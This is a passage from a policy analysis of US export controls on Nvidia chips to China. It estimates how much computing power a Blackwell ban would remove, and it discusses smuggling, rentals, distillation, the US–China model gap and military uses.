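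Equal scores also do not mean equal usefulness. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s, which provide nearly half of the licensed total and are better at generating text than their arithmetic speed suggests. Huawei's chips tend to perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest, and DeepSeek's results with the 910C would justify reducing the Chinese-made total by about a quarter. The network delay to China is not a convincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with one another, inside the data centre.

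American AI developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Together with the AI laboratories of Meta and SpaceX, they had 6.1 million, more than twice the number available to all Chinese companies for all purposes.

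### The ban against two baselines

If the president would have refused Blackwell licences anyway, the ban removes no computing power, so the replacement rate does not matter. American policy in 2026 was to refuse them.

If he would have licensed them, the loss depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought. Two reported limits on H200 sales give a rough guide. Beijing reportedly planned to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s. Washington reportedly capped licences at 75,000 chips per customer, according to King, or 750,000 for the ten approved companies. The computing power of 200,000 B300s would equal that of about 455,000 H100s, and 750,000 B300s would equal about 1.7 million.

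The 2.1 million added in 2026 already includes anything that Chinese companies obtained in place of Blackwell chips. With licences, they would therefore have added 2.1 million plus the net loss:

| Replacement rate | Net loss if 200,000 B300s were at stake | Share of the year's additions | Net loss if 750,000 were at stake | Share of the year's additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 20% | 360,000 | 15% | 1,360,000 | 39% |
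| Middle, 50% | 230,000 | 10% | 850,000 | 29% |
| High, 80% | 90,000 | 4% | 340,000 | 14% |

The three rates are assumptions, but each fits a plausible situation. The low rate fits a year in which Nvidia sells no H200s to China, BIS refuses most large rentals and Huawei is short of memory, leaving smuggling as the main source of supply. At the middle rate, Beijing also lets companies replace Blackwells with H200s. Replacing 200,000 B300s with the same number of H200s would restore 44% of the arithmetic speed and 60% of the memory bandwidth. The high rate would also require BIS to license rentals generously. Conditions in December 2026 are closest to the low rate.

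If there was a 20% chance that the president would have approved the sales, the expected loss in the middle case for 200,000 chips falls to about 46,000 H100 equivalents, or 2% of the computing power China added in 2026. For 750,000 chips and a low replacement rate, the expected loss is about 270,000 H100 equivalents, or 13%. These are annual figures, so an 18-month ban could remove 50% more.

Chinese companies already rent computing power equivalent to about a million H100s, more than twice the power of 200,000 B300s that they might never have been allowed to buy. If BIS refused the licences, the remote-access clause in the defence bill could therefore deprive China of more computing power than the bill's Blackwell ban.

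### What replaced the H20 in 2025

The best available test of the replacement rate is the spring of 2025, when the United States suddenly required licences for the H20. In the quarter to April, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the chips and could not ship another $2.5 billion. At $12,000 to $15,000 each, the total of $7.1 billion would have bought 470,000 to 590,000 H20s, with the combined arithmetic speed of 70,000 to 90,000 H100s.

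Smugglers brought in at least $1 billion of banned chips over the next three months, according to the Financial Times. Epoch AI estimates that this amounted to about 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s, with the combined computing power of 44,000 H100s. The smuggled chips had between half and two-thirds of the total arithmetic speed of the H20s ordered in one quarter, but less than a tenth of their total memory bandwidth.

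Both comparisons are rough. Smuggling had begun long before April, so some of these chips were not replacements for H20s, and the true rate could be lower. It could also be higher, because the newspaper counted only what it could document. Some customers may have ordered early because they expected a ban, which would make normal demand smaller than $7.1 billion.

The gap between the two measures is wide enough to remain despite these problems. A few thousand fast chips can restore much of the arithmetic capacity a laboratory needs for training, but a company serving millions of users also needs a lot of memory bandwidth, and smugglers supplied little of it.

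### Where the barred chips go

When chips are in short supply, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to Alibaba goes to another customer. If demand is weak, Nvidia loses the sale, and the ban costs an American company money without giving anyone else more computing power.

AI chips were in short supply in 2026. Nvidia said in August that it expected revenue to grow by about 70% in the fiscal year ending January 2028, and that customers wanted more than it could make. In November it raised the forecast to about 75% (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026). Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year to $107.6 billion.

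The barred sales look small beside Nvidia's other sales. At $40,000 each, 750,000 B300s would cost $30 billion, less than four weeks of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. They would add about 8% to the computing power Nvidia's other customers received in 2026. The same chips could have raised the computing power China added that year by more than half, so the ban would widen the gap mainly by reducing China's supply.

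Large American cloud companies would probably get many of the redirected chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their share of the world's AI computing power from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese customers could still use some of the chips if a cloud company rented them out.

Redirection works only for products that other customers want. Few buyers outside China wanted the H20, which is why Nvidia had to write off so many in 2025. A standard B300 can go to any data centre, but the B30A, which Nvidia meant for China, would have been harder to sell elsewhere.

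The shortage may also end before the ban does. Nvidia expects supply to be a bottleneck until at least January 2028, about five months before an 18-month ban would expire. Some of the demand also depends on Nvidia's own money. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories, and expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from laboratories it supports financially. If investors lost confidence in those laboratories, the loss of Chinese customers might hurt Nvidia much more.

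### Does the seller need the money for research?

Nvidia's research spending has risen without Hopper sales to China, although opponents of export controls argue that Chinese sales pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead. Nvidia reports that it shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China in the quarter to April 2026 but spent $6.3 billion on research, 58% more than a year earlier, when it was still selling the H20 there. Revenue grew even faster, so research spending fell from 9.1% of revenue to 7.7%.

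Nvidia might have spent even more on research with access to the Chinese market, but a lack of money does not seem to limit its research. In the quarter to October it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than four times its research spending in the April quarter. Lost Chinese sales are more likely to constrain research at smaller suppliers, and in years when demand elsewhere is weak.

Studies of many companies give mixed results. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that controls hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But research spending rose across the industry during the AI boom, so the finding is persuasive only if unaffected companies spent less. In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York made a stricter comparison between American suppliers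 whose Chinese customers came under export controls and similar suppliers whose customers did not. The affected suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell. That study covered controls on particular Chinese customers, mostly before the AI boom, when suppliers could not count on other buyers to take the goods.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

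In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate was based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap also depends on the task. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's best model was furthest behind in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the leading American model solved over 20% more tasks.

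Several Chinese developers say a shortage of chips is holding them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but chip embargoes. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and named the lack of computing power as the main constraint. Khawam reports that another Chinese scientist said the gap with the United States "might even be widening".

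Pottinger quoted such remarks to Congress as evidence that the controls work. The remarks are fairly strong evidence that chips are scarce, because the people quoted run the laboratories and have little to gain from discouraging their investors. But they also have a reason to blame their hardware when an American model beats theirs, and to remind Beijing that they need its support.

These comparisons do not separate the effect of chips from that of other differences between the two countries' laboratories, such as funding, data and how early they started. But the lag is roughly the size expected from the difference in computing power, after accounting for the steady improvement in training methods.

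### How efficiency shortens a delay

AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. A developer that is short of chips can therefore reach a given level later, when it takes less computing power:

delay in years = ln(how many times more computing power is needed) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

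Suppose the largest Chinese developer controlled a fifth of the country's total, or 560,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about three times as much. The Chinese developer would need about a year to reach OpenAI's existing level if efficiency tripled each year, or about six months if efficiency improved tenfold each year. Epoch AI's measured lag of seven months falls between these two estimates, but the one-fifth share is a guess, and several other explanations would also fit the lag.

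The same formula can be used to roughly estimate how long a Blackwell ban would delay Chinese companies. They would have about 4.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, assuming none of the older chips had worn out. In the harshest case in the table, they would have had 28% more with licences. The ban would then delay them by less than three months at a threefold yearly gain, or about three weeks at a sixtyfold gain. In the middle case for 200,000 chips, the delay would be about two weeks at the threefold rate.

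American laboratories use the same efficiency improvements as Chinese ones and can apply them to more chips, so efficiency does not make chip controls pointless, despite what critics sometimes conclude. It helps a Chinese laboratory reach last year's American level without closing the gap with this year's. Finding the improvements also takes many experiments, which need chips. A laboratory short of computing power for years could therefore fall behind in methods too, and the formula would then understate the delay.

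### Learning from other companies' models

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, often including the reasoning steps, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets the developer skip much of the trial and error that went into building the stronger model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. A chip ban can hardly prevent a company from training a model with 100 billion parameters on that data once, because doing so would take about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly 0.2% of the computing power needed to train the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens.

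Distillation still requires a capable base model, which takes thousands of chips to train. The student model rarely surpasses its teacher in the skills it copies, so distillation helps lagging developers stay close to the leader more than it helps them overtake. American companies can detect and block some of the accounts used for distillation, so controls on access to models may do more to limit it than controls on chips.

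Open models, whose weights anyone can download, further weaken the link between computing power and AI capability. A Chinese company can build on another company's model without paying for the original training. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Users elsewhere can run that model on their own Nvidia chips, so the laboratory gains customers and influence abroad without needing the hardware to serve them.

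### Training, serving users and military use

Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. So one well-supplied laboratory could produce a strong model even if China as a whole were short of chips. The ban would make this harder by raising the price of a large cluster and limiting the choice of suppliers, but Chinese companies can still train on H200s, rented or smuggled Blackwells, and perhaps soon on Ascends.

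A chip shortage is hardest to escape in serving users, because each additional user needs more chips and efficiency gains may attract new users as fast as they free up capacity. This leaves less computing power for research. An Alibaba scientist said that meeting customers' orders took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to next-generation research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

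A ban is weakest against military use of models that already exist. An army could summarise intelligence reports or plan logistics by running a downloaded model on a few dozen chips, which smugglers can supply. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military chatbot on Llama, an open model from Meta. Many weapons, such as drones that recognise targets, use small models that run on ordinary processors.

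Supporters of the ban can answer that the most worrying military uses need far more computing power. A state that wanted to run thousands of AI agents at once to search for weaknesses in foreign software would need a large data centre and a near-frontier model, and a chip shortage could limit both. But a government can claim the country's chips first, and might take them from shopping and entertainment services before its own programmes went short. A 10% cut in the national total could therefore reduce the military's supply by less than 10%.

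### What studies of the controls compare

To measure the controls' overall effect, a researcher would need to know how China's AI industry would have developed without them. No other country is similar enough to China to show this, so each study uses a more limited comparison.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) compares the best chip on the market with the best one that China may buy. The gap in total processing performance is almost 24-fold if the limit is the H20 and about 3.5-fold if the H200 is allowed. The decision to allow the H200 therefore closed most of the gap that a Blackwell ban is supposed to protect. These figures assume perfect enforcement and don't account for how many chips China gets, so they show the most that the rules could achieve per chip.

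Another approach is to compare what Chinese developers did before and after the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the restrictions raised costs and uncertainty, and that Chinese companies adjusted with efficient models and better software. It suggests that the controls may also have made open models more attractive. The timing is consistent with this account, but developers everywhere were trying to cut costs in those years, and newcomers often publish models to win users. The controls probably strengthened trends that would have existed anyway.

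Both sides cite DeepSeek more than any other example, but it is a poor test of export bans. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses its success with H800s to argue that clever algorithms can overcome hardware limits. However, the early rules allowed sales of the H800 even though it matched the H100's speed on AI arithmetic, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them. DeepSeek's V3 shows what good engineers could do with that loophole, and is weak evidence about a ban that also covers arithmetic speed.

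Market shares can mislead in a similar way. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and says that restrictions have not slowed the AI sector. That share is consistent with the channel estimates, in which Chinese companies made 1.1 million of the 1.2 million H100 equivalents that entered the market legally that year. But a supplier's share also rises when a competitor leaves, even if customers get fewer chips than they wanted. The figure also excludes smuggled and rented chips, which leading laboratories often prefer.

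The November 2026 rental rule may provide a more useful test, because the affected Chinese companies differ widely in how much computing power they rent. If those that lose the most capacity release weaker models, raise prices or limit new users over the following year, while similar companies with chips in China do not, researchers will have a much better estimate of how much losing computing power reduces AI capability.
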